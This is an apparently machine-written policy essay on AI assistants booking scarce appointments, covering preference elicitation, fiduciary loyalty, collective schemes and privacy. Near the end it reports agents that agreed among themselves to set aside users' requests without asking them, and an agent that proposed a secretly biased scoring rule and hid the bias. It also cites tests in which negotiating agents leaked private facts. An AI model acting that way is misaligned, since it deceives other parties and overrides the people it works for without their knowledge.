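In half of the towns where everyone has an assistant, the platform could also add a simple rule, such as a live calendar or a small fee per request, to see how much of any loss the rule recovers. To measure preferences instead of assuming them, researchers could offer a random sample of customers money to give up their bookings and see how much they would accept. They would also need to record the hours plumbers spend on requests, and use different models in different towns to see whether crowding is worse when assistants are alike. The trial should run for at least a year, so that plumbers have time to hire.

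## How well assistants know what their users want

Simulations often skip the difficult task of learning what a user wants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, gives each AI agent in a small job market a "True Preference List" that ranks five companies, along with everyone else's lists. A real assistant has to work out such a list from what its user says and does, which economists call elicitation.

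The four arrangements differ in how much an assistant must know about its user's preferences. For a clearinghouse, it needs a full ranking of the options before the clearinghouse runs. With prices, it needs to know how strongly the user prefers one option to another, such as whether a 9:00 slot is worth $15 more to them than an afternoon one. With shared data, such as a feed of open slots, it only has to pick one. Negotiation happens in steps, so the assistant can find out what its user wants as offers arrive.

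### Tastes that fit on a form

In *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-sided Marketplaces*, Peng Shi (2023) compares ways of matching customers with service providers by how much communication each method needs to reach a good outcome. Shi calls preferences easy to describe if a platform can infer them accurately enough from a standard questionnaire. Someone who wants two hours of cleaning on Tuesday can say so on a form. Parents looking for a nanny can list the hours and pay, but probably not what would make them trust one person over another.

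Central matching, which TaskRabbit uses, works well when both sides' preferences are easy to describe. If only the providers' preferences are easy to describe, they can list their conditions in a directory for customers to browse, as Airbnb hosts do. If neither side's preferences are, both sides need to be able to search for and contact each other, as on Care.com.

Suppose each customer would be happy with one provider in ten, and each provider with one customer in ten. If nobody can describe what they want, a customer has to look at about 100 profiles and write to about ten providers to find one who accepts. If providers publish their conditions, the customer can skip those who would refuse, and only has to look at about ten profiles and write to one provider. If customers can describe their tastes too, the platform can match them using one form from each side.

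In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, free-text descriptions made central matching the better method in more cases. Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning and John Horton tested such descriptions in an experiment with people, who wrote what they liked and disliked about roles they might be assigned. A language model then estimated numerically how much each person would value each role. The estimates included the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order, so the researchers could use a method that gives everyone the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting particular roles. In a follow-up, when many people wanted the same roles, participants preferred the matches based on the model's estimates to simpler alternatives.

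That is encouraging for clearinghouses, but describing a handful of roles is a much smaller task than ranking thousands of jobs. People may also leave out things they take for granted, such as not wanting to work nights.

### When the assistant knows little

An assistant that knows little about its user has to choose what suits most people, which also makes crowding worse. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* reports tests of four assistants, including Muse and dots, in 11,307 runs. When one assistant picked a product for a broad request, at least one of the others picked it too 73 percent of the time. In nearly a quarter of cases, all four had the same top choice.

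Assistants chose differently when they knew a little more about the user. In tests run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company that serves large sellers, assistants choosing between two hairdryers took the cheaper Shark in 91 percent of runs. They chose the Dyson in 51 percent of runs when the user had fine or color-treated hair, and by a wide margin when the user needed a hairdryer every day. The firm presents the results as advice on how to get chosen, but they suggest that learning more about users' needs would spread requests out even without any other coordination, at least where those needs differ.

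It is harder to check whether an assistant knows a particular person. Researchers have built AI copies of individuals from interviews, surveys and public writing, and tested them with standard questionnaires and economic games. *Who are you?* (2026) warns that a model can be accurate about a population but wrong about individuals in it. If 70 percent of patients prefer mornings, a model that assigns that preference to a random 70 percent of them gets the total right but would get 42 percent of the individuals wrong. The paper therefore compares a machine's imitation of someone with imitations by that person's friends, which is a much harder standard to meet.

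### Two meetings or unlimited clones

Better search can't make up for poor knowledge of the user, according to a theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, by the economist Annie Liang (2025). The model treats a personality as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Two people are more compatible the closer their points are. Each person's AI clone is a noisy copy, so its point is some distance from the person's own.

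Liang compares two ways to find a partner or an employee. In one, each person meets a certain number of random people and chooses the most compatible. In the other, a platform pairs people whose AI clones are most compatible. She proves that some finite number of meetings gives a better expected match than a search over infinitely many clones. If personality has enough dimensions, two meetings suffice.

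The first result holds because, even if the platform has unlimited clones and finds one identical to yours, both clones are wrong about their owners, so the two people still differ. Adding more clones doesn't reduce that difference, but meeting more people in person eventually turns up someone more like you.

A calculation with 100 traits shows what the second result depends on. It assumes that the traits are independent and follow bell curves. The mismatch between two people is the sum of their squared differences across the traits, scaled so that strangers average 200. Error is the variance of the clone's mistakes on a trait, relative to the actual variance of that trait among people.

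| How the match comes about | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| One random meeting | 200 |
| Better of two random meetings | 186 |
| Identical clones, error equal to the real variation | 100 |
| Identical clones, error 20 times the real variation | 190 |
| Better of two meetings with people whose clones are identical to yours, error 20 times the real variation | 177 |

Meeting two people helps little because, over 100 traits, nearly all strangers are about equally different from you. In this example, two meetings still work better than clones if the clones' error is more than about 13 times the real variation. If the error only equals the real variation, you would have to meet roughly a million people to do as well as the clones.

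Having many traits doesn't by itself favor meetings over clones. If clones stay equally accurate about each trait as traits are added, the extra traits help the clones, because many small clues add up. In this calculation, two meetings do better than clones only if the clones' accuracy on each trait falls as traits are added. This can happen if people's overall differences stay the same size but are spread over more traits, while the error on each trait doesn't shrink. With k traits, the benefit of a second meeting then falls roughly as 1/√k, and the benefit of clones falls faster, as 1/k.

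Liang's comparison also assumes that a meeting is a perfect test of compatibility, which a job interview isn't, and that the platform's match is final. If people can instead meet the candidates their clones suggest, as in the last row of the table, even very poor clones are useful.

Errors that all clones share matter less for judging compatibility than they do at the clinic, where a shared bias toward mornings causes crowding. If a model makes everyone seem more cheerful than they are by the same amount, two people with identical clones are still alike. Liang's result matters most for choices that depend on compatibility, such as choosing a flatmate or an employee, and very little for booking an oil change.

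### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, measured how much assistants knew about what their users wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each person's assistant then pitched, haggled and made deals with the others on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part.

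Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with their assistants'. After a five-minute chat, the assistant's ranking matched its user's on 61 percent of pairs of books, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Coin tosses would match on 22 or 23.

Anthropic calls 61 percent agreement surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but it means the assistant has only a rough idea of the reader's taste. If the reader's enjoyment and the assistant's estimates both follow bell curves, that rate implies a correlation of about 0.34 between them. Compared with a random book, the assistant's favorite among the ten would then improve the reader's enjoyment, on average, by only about a third as much as the reader's own favorite would.

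The assistants traded well with what they knew, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. A central match that used the same rankings would have had the same gap, so a better chat would probably have helped these readers more than a better trading rule. In Project Deal, one assistant judged its user's taste well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one.

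Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that half of the assistants were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. These cooperative assistants accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Ruthless assistants scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, but assistants running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku.

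These scores are based on Claude's rankings of the books, not the participants' own, so they measure how well an assistant got what it predicted its user wanted. A strong model that predicts someone's taste poorly may just be more effective at getting them the wrong book.

### One mistake under three arrangements

Suppose Ben's assistant knows that he likes mornings but not that he has to be at work by ten. The assistant believes noon is worth 36 points to him, but the true value is 9. It still ranks the three slots correctly, so it is wrong only about how strongly he prefers one to another.

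This error makes no difference in a clearinghouse that gives priority by arrival, because such a clearinghouse uses only Ben's ranking of the times. If priority depends on urgency, the assistant reports that Ben would lose 4 points instead of 31 by moving from 9:00 to noon. That puts him behind Ana and Chloe, and he gets 15:00.

With prices of 15 points for 9:00, 5 for noon and 0 for 15:00, the assistant picks noon because it expects Ben to come out 31 points ahead there, compared with 25 at 9:00. Ben pays 5 points for a slot that is actually worth 9 to him. Ana then takes 9:00 and Chloe takes 15:00.

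In the negotiation case, Ben and Chloe start with the times the queue assigned them, 15:00 for Ben and noon for Chloe. Ben's assistant thinks swapping with Chloe is worth 31 points to him, and she needs at least 5 to agree. If they split the supposed gain of 26 points equally, Ben gives Chloe 18 points for a swap that is really worth 4 to him.

| | Ben's result, assistant right | Ben's result, assistant wrong | Total, right | Total, wrong |
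|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse, priority by arrival | 5 | 5 | 110 | 110 |
| Clearinghouse, priority by urgency | 40 | 5 | 130 | 110 |
| Prices | 25 | 4 | 130 | 109 |
| Negotiation | 11⅔ | −9 | 130 | 109 |

Ben's results are what his slot is worth to him minus what he pays. Negotiation is the only method that leaves him worse off than having no appointment, because the assistant's mistake also affects how much it is willing to pay. But negotiation also gives the assistant the best chance to catch the mistake, because it can show Ben a concrete offer before accepting, and he can quickly say that noon is no good.

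A clearinghouse based on rankings still works if an assistant misjudges how strongly its user prefers one option to another, but not if it gets the order wrong. By Shi's distinction, it is therefore better suited to errands with few relevant features, such as check-ups, than to finding a therapist. Deferred acceptance needs a patient's second choice only if the first clinic turns the patient away, so a clearinghouse that runs over a day or two could let assistants wait until then to ask, and most users would never have to rank the whole list.

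With a feed, the mistake makes Ben's assistant too willing to move to noon when it sees that 9:00 is crowded. If patients can change slots freely until a deadline, Ben can still correct the mistake unless someone else has taken 9:00.

### When to ask again

An assistant could avoid most mistakes by asking about everything, but then it would save its user little work. Shahidi and colleagues describe the choice to use an assistant as a trade-off between the quality of decisions and the effort saved. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their AI agents produced would take half the work week. Most people have assistants that produce far less, but they also have less time to spend on them.

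A question is worth asking if the better choice it makes possible is worth more than the interruption. Suppose Ben's assistant has the clinic's prices and estimates that noon is equally likely to be worth 36 or 9 points to him. Without asking, it should book 9:00, which leaves him 25 points ahead for certain, because noon would leave him only 17.5 ahead on average. If it asks, it can book noon only when that is better, which leaves him 28 points ahead on average, 3 more than without asking.

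The value of asking depends on how sure the assistant is. If it is 95 percent sure that noon suits him, asking is worth about 1 point. Asking is worth most, nearly 5 points, when the assistant is about 78 percent sure, because the two slots then look equally good and the answer decides between them. An assistant should therefore ask when it is close to indifferent between options that could turn out very differently. If the options would turn out about the same, as with two equally good garages, it can pick either one without asking.

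This rule works only if the assistant estimates its own uncertainty accurately. An assistant that is confidently wrong about Ben's mornings won't ask him. Requiring the user's approval before any commitment that is hard to undo, however confident the assistant is, protects against that. Anthropic left such checks out of Project Deal but said it didn't think agents should work that way in the real world. Clubic, citing sources of the *Financial Times*, reports that the company is preparing negotiating standards for its agents and wants to settle when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation.

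An assistant can also reuse one answer for many errands. If Ben says he starts work at ten, his assistant can use this when booking the dentist and the garage as well, so a question worth 3 points today might be worth 60 over the next twenty bookings. This is a good reason to ask about lasting constraints early, though the assistant then holds more information about Ben that it could reveal.

Asking Ben also takes time, and an offer may expire before he sees his phone. The clinic could hold the 9:00 slot for an hour while he decides. But if every assistant asks for a hold on every slot it is considering, the clinic will look full when it isn't, so holds should be short or carry a small charge.

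## Whether a loyal assistant may join a collective scheme

Ana was first in the clinic's queue and got the 9:00 appointment, which is worth 60 points to her. The best assignment gives her noon, worth 50, so that Ben can come early. When the clinic asks her to move, it isn't obvious that an assistant loyal to Ana may agree, even if it knows exactly what she wants.

### What the law means by loyalty

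Agency law governs people and companies that act for others, such as estate agents, brokers and lawyers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so its summaries aren't statutes, but courts often follow them. Section 8.01 requires a representative to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship, where the principal is the person or company represented. A representative may not take a material benefit from a third party for work done in that role, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. It must also follow the principal's lawful instructions.

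Trust law is stricter with trustees, who manage property for other people and must act solely in those people's interests. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. Lawyers call both kinds of relationship fiduciary.

The duty exists because principals can't watch everything their representatives do. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, describes an adviser whose pay rises with returns and who therefore takes more risk than the client wants. Ana is in a similar position to that client because she can see that she got noon, but not whether her assistant gave up an earlier slot or never tried for one.

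No general law clearly imposes this duty on AI assistants. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between one person and another, and software isn't a legal person. The company that runs the assistant is, so a court could treat the company as the user's representative if it had agreed to act for the user and under the user's control. Clubic notes that the French Civil Code has had rules since 1804 for people who authorize others to act for them, but an AI system isn't a legal person in France either. A broker who owes clients loyalty still owes it when software does the work, so Anthropic slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet." Still, Ana couldn't count on winning a lawsuit over her 9:00 slot.

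Lange argues that many assistant companies already meet the legal test for a fiduciary relationship. Such a relationship can arise without a contract that creates it, when one party undertakes to act for another who reasonably relies on this. In his view, a company undertakes to act for the user when it designs an assistant that presents itself as doing so, even if the terms of service deny it. His argument would cover a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information. Lange is an ethicist, and courts may not share his reading of the doctrine.

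### Information fiduciaries and their critics

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries." He argued that these companies, like doctors and lawyers, invite trust and learn a lot about people who know little about them, so they shouldn't use what they learn against those people. He made their duties narrower than a doctor's because users expect online companies to earn money from data. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies the fiduciary idea to conversational assistants, and it also starts with the example of a patient who has to rely on a physician's expertise.

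Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty of loyalty in 2021. It would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The rule on design matters most for assistants, since a company could keep Ana's data safe and still build an assistant that favors clinics that pay the company.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If such a company earns its money by holding users' attention for advertisers, it can't serve its users faithfully without giving up much of its income. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make stronger measures, such as breaking up companies, seem unnecessary.

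Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would come before shareholders' profits. This resolves the legal conflict, but directors would still have reason to interpret the duty as narrowly as the courts allow. The objection is weaker for an assistant funded by its users than for one funded by fees from businesses.

All these proposals concern conflicts between a company and its users. A collective scheme also creates conflicts between users, which Lange leaves for later work.

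### The argument against joining

The case for refusing can be put as a short argument:

1. A loyal assistant takes the best available option for its user.
2. A collective scheme sometimes gives that user a worse one.
3. A loyal assistant must therefore refuse to join the scheme, or defect when it assigns its user the worse option.

Ana seems to fit this exactly. The best option available to her is 9:00, the scheme gives her noon, and she loses 10 points.

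*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) supports the first premise. It interprets loyalty as maximizing the principal's benefit above all else, except where that would break the law. On this view, an assistant is disloyal if it puts its developer's values above its user's and the user is worse off as a result.

But users may want things besides the best deal for themselves. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and that he saw the market as a chance to help people explore hobbies. An assistant that pushed those colleagues for the best possible price would have failed him. Another participant told Claude to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Representatives who spend a client's money on themselves normally breach their duty, but this client had asked for it. If Ana would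 happily give up 10 points so that Ben could gain 35, a loyal assistant should move her, but it can't assume that she would.

Pigou's roads help to separate two meanings of the second premise. Under the even split, no driver is worse off than without the scheme. But a driver assigned to the wide road could save time by switching to the narrow one while everyone else follows the rules. If loyalty requires breaking the rules whenever that helps the user, 100 loyal assistants will send all their users back to the narrow road.

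In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the same problem among parents. Two parents can each save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Even parents who cared only about their own children would do better to make a binding agreement to save each other's. Likewise, an assistant that cares only about its user has good reason to join a scheme that binds everyone, if its user ends up better off.

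Van Loo describes how this could happen with phone companies and banks if assistants quickly moved millions of customers to whichever company had the best deal, which he calls "hyperswitching." Each move would save its user money. But if a quarter of Apple's Siri users changed phone companies on its advice, several large carriers would lose customers at once. Companies might prepare for this by hoarding cash or colluding on prices, and some might fail, so users could pay for the disruption. He adds that extreme switching may never occur in many industries, partly because sellers can take on only so many new customers at short notice.

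The clinic is a harder case than the roads. Once Ana knows she is first in the queue, she loses by joining even if everyone else follows the rules.

### Consent before the queue forms

The evening before, Ana doesn't know that she will be first. If the three assistants are equally fast, she has an equal chance of each slot, worth 40 points on average. The scheme gives her noon for certain, worth 50 points, so she should agree to it if the clinic asks her that evening.

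John Harsanyi and John Rawls based theories of justice on this kind of question, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average welfare, and Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. The clinic's best assignment meets both standards. It has the highest total, and everyone gets at least 40 points, while every other assignment leaves somebody with 10 or less.

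However, people do know some things about themselves the evening before. Chloe knows that she is flexible.

| | Average in the queue | Best assignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Ben | 18 | 40 | +22 |
| Chloe | 45 | 40 | −5 |

Chloe's assistant should therefore turn the scheme down unless somebody compensates her. Ben could give her 5 points and still gain 17. She might have agreed without compensation before she knew what kind of patient she would be, but she wasn't asked at that stage. Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical agreement doesn't count as a contract.

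According to the American Law Institute, a principal's actual consent excuses what would otherwise be a breach only if the representative acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that could affect the decision. The consent must cover either a particular act or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line in the terms of service that lets an assistant "consider the interests of others" is probably too vague. Ana's consent would more plausibly be valid if she agreed that her assistant may accept an appointment up to three hours later when a clinic's published rule gives the earlier slot to a more urgent patient. The company would have to tell Chloe that flexible patients tend to lose out before she agreed to the same thing.

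Ana may also change her mind when she learns that she is first. Under the same rules, a principal can generally withdraw a representative's authority at any time, even if the two have agreed otherwise, so her assistant couldn't ignore her and take the noon slot. To hold her to the scheme, the clinic would need a commitment from Ana herself, such as a contract, and a loyal assistant would explain that commitment to her before she made it.

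### A year of bookings

Supporters of a scheme can also argue that an assistant should be loyal to its user's long-term interests, even if that means a worse result on a particular day. American courts judge a trustee's investments as a whole, so a single investment that loses money isn't necessarily a breach of duty. Users could judge an assistant the same way, over a year of bookings.

Suppose three patients visit the clinic every month. Each month, one has Ana's needs, one has Ben's and one has Chloe's, and each patient is equally likely to be in any of these positions. The queue gives each patient about 34 points per visit on average, and the scheme gives about 43. After 12 visits, each can expect to be 108 points ahead under the scheme. A patient whose other visits are split evenly between Ana's position and Ben's loses overall only if they are in Chloe's position, the flexible one,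 more than about three-quarters of the time.

But Chloe may be retired and flexible every month, in which case she loses 5 points per visit compared with the queue, or 60 a year. Adding up a year of bookings doesn't help her because Ben gets the gains from her losses, whereas in a trust the same people bear the losses and receive the gains.

Chloe's assistant could keep a running estimate of what she has lost and leave the scheme when the total passes a limit she has set. The scheme could also compensate her. In the virtual currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an assistant that gives way earns credits to spend later. That works for people whose needs vary, but someone who never needs priority at the clinic has no use for credits there. Chloe would need money, or credits she could use elsewhere. The clinic has good reason to offer her one or the other, because she is the only one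 of the three who can take 15:00 without losing much.

There is a little evidence on how much users lose when their assistants consider other people. Anthropic's book swap compared ruthless assistants with cooperative ones. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the ruthless ones did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss from cooperating was therefore small, but someone like Chloe could still bear most of it.

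### Rules that bind every representative

Another defense of joining compares assistants with lawyers, who owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. An American lawyer may not lie to a judge, and must point out a binding precedent against her own client if the other side has missed it. Her client may lose as a result, but she hasn't been disloyal. Similarly, a stockbroker can't sell on an exchange that has halted trading, however much a client would gain. An assistant might likewise owe its user the best result that fair rules allow.

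This is a good argument for honesty within a scheme. If Ana's assistant refuses to keep her 9:00 slot by exaggerating her urgency, Ana has no more reason to complain than a client whose lawyer won't forge a document.

The comparison with a lawyer's duties to the court is a weaker argument for joining a scheme in the first place. Those duties mostly forbid cheating and don't require her to give up a good case because the other side needs the money more. Giving up the 9:00 slot for Ben is closer to giving up such a case. Courts also have public authority to make their rules, which a clinic or an assistant company may lack.

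Ana may not even know there is a scheme. Inc. Russia reports that the three agents Anthropic told to rewrite the same program in different languages sometimes agreed to a tournament whose losers would give way, even if this meant departing from the user's original request. The truce may well have been better than continued sabotage, but the agents didn't ask the people whose instructions they were setting aside. In several cases, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a scoring method that looked neutral but favored that agent, and took care to hide the bias.

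Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that people can authorize their assistants to make deals, and asks who has a say in the rules that emerge from those deals. Suppose Ben's assistant suggests that whoever travels farthest should go first, and Ana's assistant accepts because the rule sounds fair. Ana would be following a rule she has never seen, and wouldn't know that Ben lives an hour away. An assistant should ask its user before accepting a new rule for sharing, unless the user has already approved that type of rule.

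A collective scheme may still affect users who refuse to join. If it assigns most of the clinic's slots overnight, a patient outside the scheme has to choose from what is left in the morning. Refusing therefore protects a user only if the clinic reserves some slots for people outside the scheme.

### Giving way for Ben or for a fee

So far, Ana has moved to noon for Ben's sake. Suppose instead that the clinic pays the company behind her assistant $2 for each patient the assistant moves out of the morning. Ana loses the same 10 points, but the company now moves her to earn the $2 rather than to help Ben.

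The American Law Institute has specific rules against this second kind of disloyalty. A representative may not take benefits from third parties or act for the other side without the principal's informed consent. For Lange, the wrong lies in the reason for the decision. The company would breach its duty even if Ana happened to prefer noon, because it had its own stake in where she went.

By the standard of *AI Agents and the Law*, a developer that gives away Ana's slot without asking her is also disloyal, even if it means to help another patient. That seems right, but this kind of disloyalty is easier to prevent, because Ana can knowingly agree to a rule that favors urgent patients, and her assistant can then follow it without betraying her. A company that earns $2 whenever she moves, however, has a reason to move her even when no other patient benefits.

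Real cases will often mix the two, because a scheme that helps patients can also save a company computing costs or bring it fees. Meta's planned fees on transactions Muse brings about could create such a conflict. Following fiduciary doctrine, Lange requires a company to eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. At the clinic, the company could refuse any payment that depends on which slot a user gets. Otherwise, it could separate the staff who earn the fees from those who design how the assistant chooses, and let independent reviewers see the records.

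Lange thinks it is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers to keep their revenue separate from their advice. An adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, but a company may train its assistant on the same measure that determines its revenue. For example, if the company earns a fee for every booking and rewards the assistant for completing more bookings, the assistant may learn to make appointments that its users don't need.

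### Assistants that users bring and assistants that platforms supply

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" assistants from "bowling-shoe" assistants, named after the shoes a bowling alley provides. A user could take a bring-your-own assistant, such as one built on an Anthropic model, to both Walmart and Amazon. It would carry the user's instructions and data from one store to the other, and neither store would control it. A bowling-shoe assistant belongs to the platform where the transaction takes place.

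A platform's assistant is easy to set up and can use data and features that outsiders can't. But it may steer users toward whatever suits the platform, ignore better offers elsewhere and make it harder to leave. A user's own assistant is more likely to follow the user's preferences and protect their privacy, but it takes more effort or money to maintain. Platforms can also slow it down, give it less information or shut it out, as Amazon did with Muse.

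The more loyal type of assistant is also harder to coordinate. If Ana, Ben and Chloe bring assistants from three companies, any of those assistants can refuse the clinic's scheme or defect from it. A single assistant supplied by the clinic could give everyone the best assignment immediately, but no assistant would then be acting for Ana alone. The American Law Institute allows one representative to act for several principals in a transaction between them. The representative must deal fairly and in good faith with each principal, tell each that it also represents the others, and disclose whatever else could affect their decisions. A neutral mediator might meet these duties, but the clinic has its own interests, such as filling unpopular afternoon slots.

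Users might not mind if the clinic presented its assistant as a booking clerk, since customers don't expect a clerk to take their side. The problem arises when a platform's assistant claims to work for the user. On Lange's account, that claim also creates the company's duty, by encouraging the user to rely on it.

The same assistant can be either type, depending on where it is used. Muse is a user's own assistant when it books a service at an independent garage. When it deals with a business through WhatsApp, which Meta owns, it is closer to a bowling-shoe assistant, although it looks the same to the user.

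### What Anthropic is asking lawyers

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent their clients while honoring fair outcomes. It is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The open questions include when an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious. Anthropic has also considered giving agents signed documents that state the user's instructions and the rules to follow, similar to the payment mandates already in use.

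The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Insider. The report describes questions under discussion, so it doesn't show what rules Anthropic will adopt.

Anthropic had already addressed part of this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asked the model to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. Under this guidance, Ana's assistant could hold out for a good price but could not lie to Ben's. It would have no instruction to give up her slot to Ben, even if he needed it more.

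Realtid reports that the book-swap researchers also compared agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The stockbroker's duty applies to every trade, which is close to the first premise of the argument against joining. If examiners modeled certification on that duty, they would have to decide how to grade an assistant that accepted noon under a scheme its user had approved.

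### Loyalty under the four arrangements

The table shows how Ana and Chloe do under each arrangement, in points after any payments. For negotiation, they start with their slots from the original queue, worth 60 to Ana and 45 to Chloe. The other results are for patients who don't yet know their place in the queue.

| | Ana | Chloe | Main strain on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, on average | 40 | 45 | None |
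| Clearinghouse, priority by urgency | 50 | 40 | A flexible user loses by joining, and honesty can cost a user a better slot |
| Prices, revenue shared equally | 52 | 47 | The company may avoid charges that it pays itself |
| Shared data with suggested slots | 50 | 40 | Little, as long as users can decline on equal terms |
| Negotiation | 67 | 52 | The assistant can gain by deceiving the other side |

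Negotiation is the easiest scheme to reconcile with loyalty, because Ana gives up 9:00 only if she gets at least 10 points for it. The difficulty is how her assistant treats Ben, since it may earn her more by bluffing in a way that costs him money.

With prices, an assistant can choose whatever is best for its user and still help produce the best assignment, provided the user pays the charge and can afford it. A plain feed of open slots also requires no sacrifice from the user. The Ripple Effect Protocol requires more, because an assistant that honestly reports that its user would not much mind moving makes that user more likely to have to move.

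Of these methods, a clearinghouse conflicts most with an assistant's loyalty to its user, mainly when the assistant is deciding whether to join. With deferred acceptance and priority by arrival, an assistant acting alone has no reason to cheat once it has joined. But to reach 130 points, the clinic has to give priority to urgent patients. In that case, Chloe's assistant should decline to join until somebody offers her at least 5 points for her flexibility.

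## What each arrangement reveals about users

To pay Chloe for her flexibility and give Ben the early slot, the clinic has to find out that she is flexible and he isn't. The four arrangements differ in who learns such things and how much they learn.

| Arrangement | Who learns about Ben | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse, priority by arrival | The clearinghouse | His ranking of the times |
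| Clearinghouse, priority by urgency | The clearinghouse | Also that moving to noon would cost him 31 points, and perhaps why |
| Prices | The clinic and the payment company | That he paid 15 points for 9:00 |
| Shared data | Everyone who reads the feed | How many people want each slot |
| Negotiation | Ana's and Chloe's assistants | Whatever his assistant lets them know |

A ranking of three times reveals little, since all three patients submit the same one. A ranking of ten clinics with a fertility clinic at the top reveals far more. Ben buys 9:00 even though noon costs 10 points less, which shows that 9:00 is worth at least 10 points more to him, but not that the difference is 31. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the central office would learn the exact figure, because everyone reports all their values.

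The company behind an assistant may learn more than any of these. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all use the same company's assistant, that company could hold all nine values in the clinic's table, whichever arrangement the clinic chooses. Shahidi and colleagues expect assistants to make detailed rankings easy to produce, and those rankings would also create larger stores of personal data.

### When consent isn't enough

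*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the central claim of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity: sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the same facts shouldn't reach a bank's loan officer.

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender and recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it moves. Consent is only one possible term, so a user's agreement doesn't settle whether a flow is right. Suppose Ben tells the clinic about a medical condition and ticks a box that lets it share data with "partners." The clinic then sells a list of its urgent patients to a lender. Ben agreed, but patients confide in clinics on the understanding that the information will be used to treat them. If they expected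 lenders to get it, some would hide their symptoms and receive worse care.

One person also can't consent to revealing another's information. If Ana and Chloe tell each other that they asked for 9:00, and the feed shows three requests for that time, they know that Ben asked for it too.

The theory doesn't favor secrecy for its own sake. Ben's assistant should tell the clinic that he has to be at work by ten, because the booking depends on it. The theory is harder to apply where customs haven't formed yet, as with what one patient's assistant may tell another's.

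### What assistants give away in conversation

Negotiation relies most on an assistant's discretion, and tests from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust that discretion. In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), groups of three to seven AI agents negotiated 200 matters such as budgets and admissions, with up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. Each agent held private facts that affected the outcome. In one example, a chairman supports a solar project because he expects a personal donation. Saying so would be a full leak, and saying only that the project would help his finances would be a partial one. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked in full or in part, as judged by GPT-5.

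| Model | Not told which facts were private | Told which facts were private |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most of these leaks were hints, though a hint may be all the other side needs. When GPT-5 was told which facts to protect, it revealed only 5 percent of them in full.

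Agents are more likely to leak private facts when they question each other. An earlier version of the test, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), counted only exact disclosures by four older models. The models leaked in 16 to 29 percent of cases when the agents didn't ask about each other's information, and in 50 to 60 percent when they did.

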